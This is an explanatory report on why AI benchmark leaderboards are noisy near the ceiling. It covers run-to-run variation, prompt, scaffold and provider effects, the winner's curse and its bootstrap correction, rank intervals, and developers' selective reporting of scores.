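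A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of the text. After that, the agent reads different files, runs different commands and may end up with a different fix. The spread between runs at temperature 0 was about as large as at the usual temperatures.

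*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests models on web development, compares setups that differ only in what happens after a failed first attempt, so first-attempt results should be identical. Yet at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail, as did 104 of 820 with a second model. Most of these changes cancel out in the overall score. If a model passes task i with probability pᵢ, two runs disagree on that task with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so a disagreement rate of 11.5% implies run-to-run noise of about 0.8 points on 980 tasks. The changes may not cancel out within a single project, which has few tasks, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25%.

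### Noise in a difference between two models

A ranking depends on differences between models' scores, and the balance between question-sampling noise and run-to-run noise is different for these differences than for single scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that run-to-run noise usually contributed more of the error in a difference. On MATH-500, question-sampling noise was typically less than half as large as run-to-run noise.

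The two studies measured different quantities, so this result doesn't contradict the LeetCode one. When two models answer the same questions, much of the question-sampling noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the run-to-run noise of both models remains. Repeated runs therefore help more with ranking two models than with measuring one. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where averaging over many runs cuts the standard error of a typical score difference from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

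Temperature also affects whether question-sampling noise or run-to-run noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question-sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise at 0.8, though the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature to get repeatable scores may therefore leave the total noise no smaller while increasing the part that more runs can't remove.

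### Prompt format and temperature

None of these formulas includes the effect of evaluation settings. A setting that raised every model's score equally wouldn't affect ranks, so its effect on ranks depends on how much more it helps some models than others.

Prompt format was the first setting to worry researchers. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details, such as spacing and punctuation, in prompts that contained a few worked examples. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, varied by up to 76 points. For the stronger GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues showed that the order of the answer options also affects scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still reported shifts of 30 points from changing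 only the character that separates the examples.

Much of the variation between prompts came from the grading method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, it first graded the open models in a traditional way, by checking which answer option each model rated most probable. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When another model instead read the written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts fell to half a percentage point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

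Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. This is convincing for large effects, but their own results show that prompts can still change the order of closely matched models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 even with the better grader. At the top of ARC-Challenge, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 95.9%, with standard deviations across prompts of about 0.4 and 0.5 points. If prompts affect the two models independently, the model with the lower average would score higher on about a third of prompts.

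For more recent models, the drop in score depends on what the tester changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Damage to words, such as typos and split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Rewording lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. Each figure is the drop under the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change lowered scores less. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning nearly switched off, which is not how people use it for hard questions. The rewording figures are more relevant to leaderboards, because two careful testers would rarely differ in their number of typos.

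Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each version once, so this figure mixes run-to-run noise with the effect of the prompt, and some rankings would have changed if they had repeated the original questions. They acknowledge this for their estimates of variance, which they call upper bounds. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variation in whether models passed came from changes in the prompt. They suggest that many models now know the material about equally well, so the main remaining difference between them is robustness to odd wording.

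With clean text and full reasoning, the effect is small. Ku tried three prompts on the law school questions. One contained only the question, another described an expert and gave a method to follow, and the last required a single-letter answer.

| Model | Bare question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
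| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |

No score moved by more than 0.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Ku concludes that prompt design makes no difference to reasoning models on this test. That is a fair description of the scores, but the four models ranked in a different order under each of the three prompts. Because Ku ran each prompt only once, we can't tell whether the wording or ordinary run-to-run noise changed the order. The cause hardly matters to someone reading the ranking.

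In a newsletter post on the difficulties of running benchmarks, Epoch AI described a similar test with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a six-point difference is about 12 questions. The differences were not significant, and Epoch AI saw variation of that size even without changing anything. Four public programs for running GPQA Diamond use four different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

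Temperature can greatly affect some models' scores. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and at 0. Setting every model to 0 for fairness would therefore lower DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points and barely change Devstral-2's. Testers can't always use the same temperature for every model, because some developers don't let users set it.

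### Scaffolds

For agents, the scaffold usually has a larger effect than the prompt or temperature. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI states that performance depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's capabilities.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the US government's CAISI, has since published newer figures for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results developers reported with results from running every model on the same simple scaffold, Terminus-2.

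| Model | Score reported by developer | Score on Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 comes first in one column and last in the other. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6's six-point lead over GPT-5.4 on Terminus-2 is therefore hard to explain by chance, while GPT-5.4's four-point lead in the developers' figures could be partly noise. Developers have a reason to report results from the scaffold that suits their model, though Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 was lower than the one CAIS measured.

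CAIS also ran OpenAI's models on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7%, still three points short of OpenAI's figure. Smaller models gained much more. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, went from 37.4% on Terminus-2 to 52.1% on Codex, which moved it from just behind the larger GPT-5.4 mini to just ahead of it.

Either column can be defended as the fair one. A shared scaffold gives every model the same setup, but a model that its developer trained to use particular tools does worse without them. When each model runs in its developer's own scaffold, the ranking compares whole products, not just models. Epoch AI recommends a shared scaffold for comparing models and the leading products for finding out the most AI can do. A leaderboard that mixes the two kinds of scaffold has no clear meaning.

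Scaffolds also change over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and limits on text length, which raised scores significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI then retested the key models and now hides older results from its chart by default. Leaving them in would have given newer models an advantage unrelated to ability.

### Providers, machines and graders

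Many companies host the same open models, but they don't all deliver the same answers. Epoch AI ran the GPQA Diamond questions on several open models through different providers, averaging over four runs, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers off early or returned nothing. One provider never received the instruction about how hard to reason, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort. These problems were worst for newly released models, whose rankings people most want to know. The programming interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scores 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through its own interface than through the standard one.

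The scores of agents that write and run programs also depend on the computing resources available to them. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic kept the scaffold and tasks the same and tried six levels of memory and processing power. The strictest setup stopped a task the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the loosest had no limit. The score was six percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setup, a difference of about five tasks.

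Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended level cut machine errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. Both approaches work under a loose limit, so a machine with a tight limit favours models that write the mathematics themselves.

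Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but didn't measure this. It advises doubting any lead of less than three points on such benchmarks until the testers have published and matched their setups. That threshold is a rule of thumb from one company's experiments with its own models, but nobody else seems to have published a better one.

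Sometimes a task won't run. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't work reliably on its machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks changes GPT-5 mini's score of about 60% by 0.1 points. The largest possible change is 3.2 points, for a model that failed all 16 and passed every other task.

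The last source of differences is the grader. Hua and colleagues found faults in how graders read answers, but even a consistent grader can measure something other than what users want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and they would not have accepted many of them. If models differ in how often their passing fixes are acceptable, a stricter grader would rank them differently.

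### Why small faults matter more near the ceiling

A fault too small to change a mid-table model's rank can decide first place. Suppose model X gets 1% of items wrong when everything works, but its provider drops 2% of requests, so it scores 97.0%. Model Y gets 2% wrong, but its provider drops only 0.5% of requests, so it scores 97.5% and ranks first. X makes half as many real mistakes but ranks lower because its provider drops more requests.

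If a model would pass a share a of the items and faults strike a share f at random, its score is a(1 − f). The next table shows how many faults it takes to cancel a real advantage. It uses the same pairs of models as before, with the stronger one 0.2 logits ahead, and assumes that only the stronger one suffers faults.

| Weaker model's true score | Stronger model's true score | Fault rate that cancels the lead | Faulty items out of 500 |
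|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 9.1% | 45 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9% | 4 or 5 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.18% | 1 |

At 50%, a tester would notice a fault rate high enough to reverse the order. At 99%, one dropped request is enough.

The assumption that faults occur at random matters. On Terminal-Bench, crashes lowered the score only slightly because they mostly hit tasks the model would have failed anyway. A model near the ceiling has almost no such tasks. If it would pass 99% of items, 99 out of 100 random crashes turn a pass into a fail. Crashes may still concentrate on the hardest items, which would reduce the effect somewhat.

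Better engineering reduces these faults but doesn't remove them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer errors and timeouts than version 3.0. In most of the remaining errors, the model refused the task or exceeded the output length limit. It is debatable whether a refusal counts as a lack of ability, and the tester chooses the length limit.

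Averaging repeated runs doesn't solve the problem either. If a provider cuts off long answers, it will do so on every run, and the average will be a more precise estimate of the wrong score. It helps to check why items failed. For its public results, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score. In its comparison of providers, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. If 2% of requests keep failing, the choice between these two rules changes the score of a model near the ceiling by about two points.

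## What ranking does to small score differences

A model's measured score is right on average, but the top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the winner's true performance, because luck helped put it first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The idea comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

### How far luck lifts the winner

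Suppose two models are equally good and their errors are independent. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected overstatement is half the expected gap. If the errors are normally distributed, the gap averages 1.13 standard errors, so the winner's score is on average 0.56 standard errors above its true score.

For k equally good models, the expected luck of the winner, in standard errors, is

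E = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. To win with luck z, a model has to draw z while the other k − 1 all draw less, and any of the k models could be the one that does it. The next table applies the formula to models that would all score 80% with unlimited measurement and that take the same 500-item test, where the standard error is 1.8 points.

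| Equally good models | Winner's expected luck (standard errors) | Overstatement if errors are independent (points) | Overstatement if errors correlate at 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With ten equally good models and independent errors, the top score would be about 82.8% and the lowest about 77.2%. The winner would lead the runner-up by about one point on average. On 500 new items, the winner's expected score would be 80%.

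Real models take the same test, so their errors are partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, a part shared by all the models accounts for 70% of the variance in each error, and a part specific to each model accounts for the other 30%. Only the specific part affects which model ranks first, and its standard deviation is √0.3, or about 0.55, times that of the whole error. This reduces the overstatement for ten models from 2.8 points to 1.5.

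The overstatement in the top score grows with the number of models that have a real chance of winning. Adding a hundred weak models to a leaderboard barely changes the top score.

### Estimating the overstatement on a real leaderboard

Nobody knows the true scores of real models, so the size of the winner's curse has to come from the leaderboard's own data. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues estimate it with a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which treats the benchmark's N tasks as a stand-in for the wider universe of tasks and draws many smaller benchmarks from them:

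1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per model.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each row back before the next draw. For 500 tasks, m is 268, which is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.
3. Score and rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
4. For the model in each position, subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences for each position, and multiply by √(m/N).

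The model that ranks first on the drawn tasks has usually scored higher on them than on the full benchmark, because a lucky draw helped it win. Its full score stands in for the unknown true score, so the difference in step 4 is an example of the winner's curse whose size is known. The multiplication in step 5 is needed because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. Drawing whole rows keeps the correlation between models, since a hard task enters or leaves the draw for all of them at once.

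An ordinary bootstrap would draw all 500. But when two models are truly tied, one still scores higher on the benchmark by luck, and the ordinary bootstrap treats that gap as real. The same model then keeps scoring higher in the redraws, so the estimate is too small. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh such gaps.

The same 5,000 draws also show how certain the order is. The share of draws in which a model takes each position gives its rank probabilities. Dropping the best 10% and worst 10% of a model's positions across the draws leaves an 80% rank interval, the range of positions it could plausibly hold. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and add models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. The first model that breaks this condition starts a new tier. They call the full report RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report)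 and want leaderboards to publish it beside the raw ranks.

The main case is SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, which had 173 entries, each a model in a particular scaffold. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and both ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. RULER lowers their scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The two leaders ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry, two tasks behind, ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders have a rank interval of 1 to 6. The intervals widen further down the ranking, and the two entries tied for ninth could each be anywhere from 5th to 21st. Thirteen entries share the leading tier.

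During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a record should lead by more than the overstatement from the winner's curse.

That rule is a rough test of a record. The previous record-holder's score was probably inflated too, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the inflation. The 0.9-point figure also applies to the leaderboard of February 2026, not the fields of 2025. But passing the test proves little. If two entries get different results on 60 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead would still be weak evidence. The seven small rises were therefore doubtful, and some of the other six may have been as well.

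Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, more than one model shared the leading tier. Six of the benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
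| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 82.01% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |

Benchmarks with fewer tasks need larger adjustments, and both benchmarks with 50 tasks need more than three points. The overstatement, like the standard error, shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. By the paper's planning rule, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

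### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues checked the correction in two ways. In the held-out test, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the top model's score was an average of 2.38 points lower on the second half. This is larger than the overstatement on a full benchmark, because half a benchmark has more noise. With the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. For second to fifth place, the correction removed about half of the error.

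The correction was less accurate in some individual cases than on average. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score fell by 7.8 points between halves, but the correction predicted a drop of only 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction worked almost perfectly for first place, but for second place it turned an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72.

In the other check, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 benchmarks with known true scores. These resembled SWE-bench Verified, including tasks that were hard for every model. The winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this to 0.21 points, and an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. The correction reduced the typical error in a single winner's score much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it removes the average effect of selection but can't measure how lucky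 a particular winner was.

### Where the assumptions matter

The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Real models differ by small amounts. In a simulation of two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, the weaker model won 43% of the time. The winner's score was about 1.2 points too high, and the correction removed all but 0.2 points of that error. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, there was almost no winner's curse, but the method still subtracted about 0.2 points, a slight overcorrection.

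The choice of m, the number of tasks in each draw, matters more than Xu and colleagues suggest. For first place alone on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment is 1.12 points with draws of 268 tasks and 1.91 with draws of 12, although they describe the adjustments as stable across a range of draw sizes. The published 0.9 is an average over the two positions that the tied leaders occupy. In their simulations, smaller draws work better when many models are exactly tied, so if the leaders really are equal, 0.9 points is probably too low.

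Their method also treats the tasks as independent, although the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. A model that handles one project's code well may score higher on all of that project's tasks. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between results within each project, the adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4, and the third-placed entry came first most often.

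Part of that shrinkage probably comes from a difference in noise levels rather than from the projects. The score adjustment scales the noise of 268 tasks down to the 500-task level, but the rank probabilities come directly from the 268-task draws, which are about 1.4 times as noisy as the real benchmark. The test with grouped projects used noise at the 500-task level, so it would have produced narrower rank intervals even if grouping made no difference. Unless the models are exactly tied, the standard version makes their order look less certain than it is.

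The size of the leading tier also depends on the confidence level chosen for the rank intervals. The tier has 13 entries at 80%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Every version leaves at least four entries sharing the lead, so the finding that SWE-bench Verified had no clear winner is solid, but the figure of 13 is much less certain. None of these figures accounts for best-of-k reporting, where a developer makes several runs and publishes only the best.

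### The winner's curse near the ceiling

Scores vary less near 100%, so one would expect the winner's curse to shrink there in points. But real gaps shrink faster than noise does. For two models with independent errors, the expected overstatement of the winner is

overstatement = s · φ(d / s)

where d is the true gap between the models and s is the standard error of the difference between their scores. Applied to the earlier pairs of models, which are 0.2 logits apart and take a 500-item test, it gives:

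| Weaker model's true score | Stronger model's true score | True gap (points) | Winner's overstatement (points) | Overstatement as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 0.36 | 7% |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.87 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 127% |

As scores rise from 50% to 99%, the overstatement in points increases a little and then falls. It is small at 50% because the better model nearly always wins without luck. At 99%, all the scores are so close together that the overstatement is small again, but it is larger than the difference in ability that the ranking is supposed to show.

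The 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* can confirm only the first half of this pattern. Only one of them, the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, has a leader above 90%. The retail part is a good comparison because it has the same number of tasks and models. The adjustment is 0.18 points for telecom, where the leader scores 98%, and 2.2 points for retail, where the leader scores 84%. By the simple formula, lower noise near the ceiling would reduce the 2.2 points only to about 0.8. The rest of the difference comes from the telecom leader's clear lead, which kept it in first place in 94% of the draws.

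Telecom's leader therefore scores near the ceiling without many models close behind, so the benchmark is not fully saturated. Its result is also sensitive to how its tasks are grouped. When Xu and colleagues grouped them into three types of customer problem, the adjustment rose to 1.05 points and the leader ranked first in only 76% of the draws, though three groups are too few to be conclusive. A proper test would need a fully saturated benchmark, and none of the 14 snapshots, taken between August 2024 and April 2026, is a clear case. SWE-bench Verified may come closest, since some of its tasks are faulty and its real ceiling is below 100%.

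### How much of the order survives

A leaderboard can be a good guide to which models are strong even when its first place is unreliable. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They estimated each model's general ability from its answers to individual questions, adjusting for the model's size, type of training and submitter. They compared the resulting ranking with the published one.

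The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, and another measure implies that about 83% of all pairs of models kept the same order. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of those in the top decile stayed in that decile. The bottom 1% was more stable than the top 1%, with 64% of its models remaining in it.

Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that top positions are very sensitive to noise. But their "noise control" replaces the average score with a different quantity, the general ability that all six benchmarks have in common, rather than redrawing questions or repeating runs. A model that is unusually good at one benchmark therefore loses that advantage when ranked by general ability instead of average score. For instance, models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did far better on the instruction-following benchmark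 but slightly worse on general ability.

Random noise alone would also be unlikely to push so many models out of the top 1%. If the scores behind both rankings followed bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.86, about half of the top 40 would stay in the top 40. Only one did, which suggests that most of the leaders had some advantage specific to the benchmarks. The result is good evidence that the very top of that leaderboard didn't reflect general ability, but weaker evidence about measurement error.

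Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, took the answers of 395 models from an older version of the same leaderboard, revealed the questions in random order, and recorded when the evidence was strong enough to say which of two models would score higher on the full benchmark. Halfway through MMLU, they could order 86% of all pairs but only 50% of the pairs among the top twenty models. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, the figures were 48% and 0%. When they picked twenty models spread across the whole MMLU leaderboard, they could order 91% of the pairs, so the top models were hard to order because their scores were close together.

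The method behind these figures also accounts for people checking leaderboards while results are still coming in. For every pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets on one outscoring the other, and the gambler's winnings measure the evidence. In a simulation with six equally good models and 200 checks, standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced a false claim at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the betting method.

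Other methods build rank intervals from direct tests between pairs of models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, count how many models are significantly better than a given one and how many are significantly worse. If three of 45 models are better and 30 are worse, the model's rank lies between 4 and 15. In their simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from an ordinary bootstrap. RULER's smaller draws are meant to handle ties better, but Xu and colleagues tested only their score correction and did not check how often their rank intervals contain the true ranks.

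Any such interval depends on what the analyst treats as a random sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* compares 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. Treating each answer as an independent observation gives almost every model one definite rank. If the analyst instead treats the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the intervals overlap, and three models could rank fourth. As with NIST's two meanings of a true score, only the wider intervals apply to new subjects. Because a very large test can establish an order from differences too small to matter in practice, the paper also proposes ignoring such differences, for example those under two points.

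First place is sometimes clear even with a careful method. When Neuhof and Benjamini analysed votes on 45 models from Arena, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank interval of exactly 1, while the next seven models had overlapping intervals between 2 and 8. A clear overall winner may not be the best model for a particular job. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used Arena votes to rank ten models separately for different kinds of prompt. Most intervals were wide, but xAI's Grok-4 was reliably first for a mix of creative prompts and reliably last for complex coding prompts.

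## Whether ranking rewards favourable reporting over ability

Luck and evaluation settings can decide the order at the top of a saturated leaderboard, so a developer who wants first place can work on the model or on the number it publishes. The argument that rankings favour work on the number has four premises:

1. Rewards such as customers, investment and publicity follow a model's rank more than its score.
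2. Near the ceiling, extra ability raises the score very little.
3. Developers can choose which runs, settings and benchmarks to publish.
4. Readers do not discount published scores for that choice.

The conclusion is that developers shift effort from building ability to reporting it well. There is good evidence that scores near the ceiling barely respond to ability and that developers have room to choose how they report results. The evidence about rewards and readers is weaker, and the conclusion also depends on the assumption that favourable reporting takes resources away from research.

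### Rank and reward

People act on leaderboards. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, cite signs that consumers, investors and technology companies treat Arena's rankings as a credible signal of quality. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work reporting a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. But the model with the higher rank also has the higher score, so a correlation can't show whether rank or score drives adoption. A better test would check whether narrow winners gain many more customers than narrow runners-up. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI models.

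Hays and colleagues take the premise to its extreme by assuming that a developer benefits from a leaderboard only by coming first. They found that a single overall leaderboard couldn't explain what developers do. OpenAI, for example, released open models that were clearly weaker than its own closed ones and had no chance of coming first. Their theory therefore includes many leaderboards, such as the best open model or the best model below a given price, and rewards first place on each. A developer who can't lead overall may then do better by specialising than by making its reported scores look better. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that some developers have kept distinct strengths over time, even as the top has become more crowded.

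Favourable reporting may be rewarded even when payment depends on the score rather than on rank. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) analyses open challenges in which a sponsor pays for each measured gain over the best score so far. The sponsor pays for lucky gains but doesn't charge for unlucky losses, so even a submission that changes nothing has a positive expected payment. That payment is the price per point times s/√(2π) (about 0.4s), where s is the standard deviation of the measured difference. Under a check based on one run, a renamed variable earned $8,480. Luck is rewarded in the same way whenever someone can keep the good results and discard the bad ones.

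### What the best of five runs is worth

An extra 0.1 logits of ability adds 2.5 points to a score of 50% but less than half a point to a score of 95%. Noise also shrinks as scores approach 100%, so saturation shifts rankings towards rewarding favourable reporting over ability only if the gain from favourable reporting shrinks more slowly than the gain from ability.

Publishing the best of several runs exploits only run-to-run noise, because the questions stay the same. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The next table is for a 500-item benchmark and a model whose run-to-run noise makes up half the variance of a single score.

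| True score | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Gain from best of five (points) | Extra items passed | Ability that would give the same gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.18 |

The gain in points falls by more than half from the first row to the last, but the difference in ability it corresponds to more than doubles, because the noise shrinks more slowly than the effect of ability on the score. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models on WinoGrande, 0.07 logits is about seven weeks of progress and 0.18 logits is four months.

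This result depends on the assumption about run-to-run noise. If a model at 95% always passes the same 475 items and always fails the other 25, five runs give identical scores and reporting the best one gains nothing. If run-to-run noise makes up a quarter of the variance, the gain at 95% is 0.13 logits. If the share drops to about 9%, the gain is no larger than for a model scoring 50% with a noise share of half. Models near the ceiling may well become this consistent on some tests, but they hadn't on the law school questions. About half of the top models' errors in a given run there were on questions they usually got right, which fits the assumed share of half fairly well.

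Best-of-k reporting also favours erratic models. If two models average 95% and one varies twice as much between runs, its best run will exceed that average by twice as much. Users get the average performance, and most would probably prefer the steadier model.

### How much room developers have

Reporting the best result from several settings can inflate a score more than reporting the best of repeated runs with one setting. Different prompts lead a model to answer different questions correctly, so a developer who picks the best of many prompts also benefits from a lucky match with the benchmark's questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the winning score shows only which prompt did best on those questions. Users need to know how well that prompt will do on new ones. They propose choosing a prompt on one part of a question set and scoring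 it on another, over many random splits. In their tests of eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this method could change whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

Published scores show some signs of such selection. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, and finds that most had reported scores above their median across a range of prompts. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked, but adds that it need not be deliberate. A developer may just publish the prompt that did best during development. Part of the gap may also be innocent, since a model may really work better with the prompt its developer designed for it.

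Choosing which benchmarks to report gives even more freedom, at least in theory. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a new method that is no better than the old one. If its inventor tests it on 20 datasets and publishes the best result, there is a 64% chance that the result will look significant at the 5% level. Asking for more datasets doesn't solve this. When the pool is large, the inventor can publish almost half of it and still appear to show a real improvement, because the average improvement in the luckier half is well above zero and a large sample makes even a small average look significant. They also compared two standard methods on 66 real datasets, and could make the method that lost on most of the 66 look like the winner by choosing which datasets to show.

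Developers of leading AI models have less freedom than that, because readers expect certain benchmarks and notice when one is missing. They still sometimes drop one, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that they can do so for strategic reasons as well as because of saturation.

Developers also average different numbers of trials, sometimes changing the number between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged five trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. Google averaged ten for Gemini 3, and OpenAI averaged four for o3-mini. These differences have little effect on the scores. The expected score is the same with five trials as with 25, and if the standard deviation between runs is 0.9 points, the run-to-run error is 0.4 points with five trials and 0.2 with 25.

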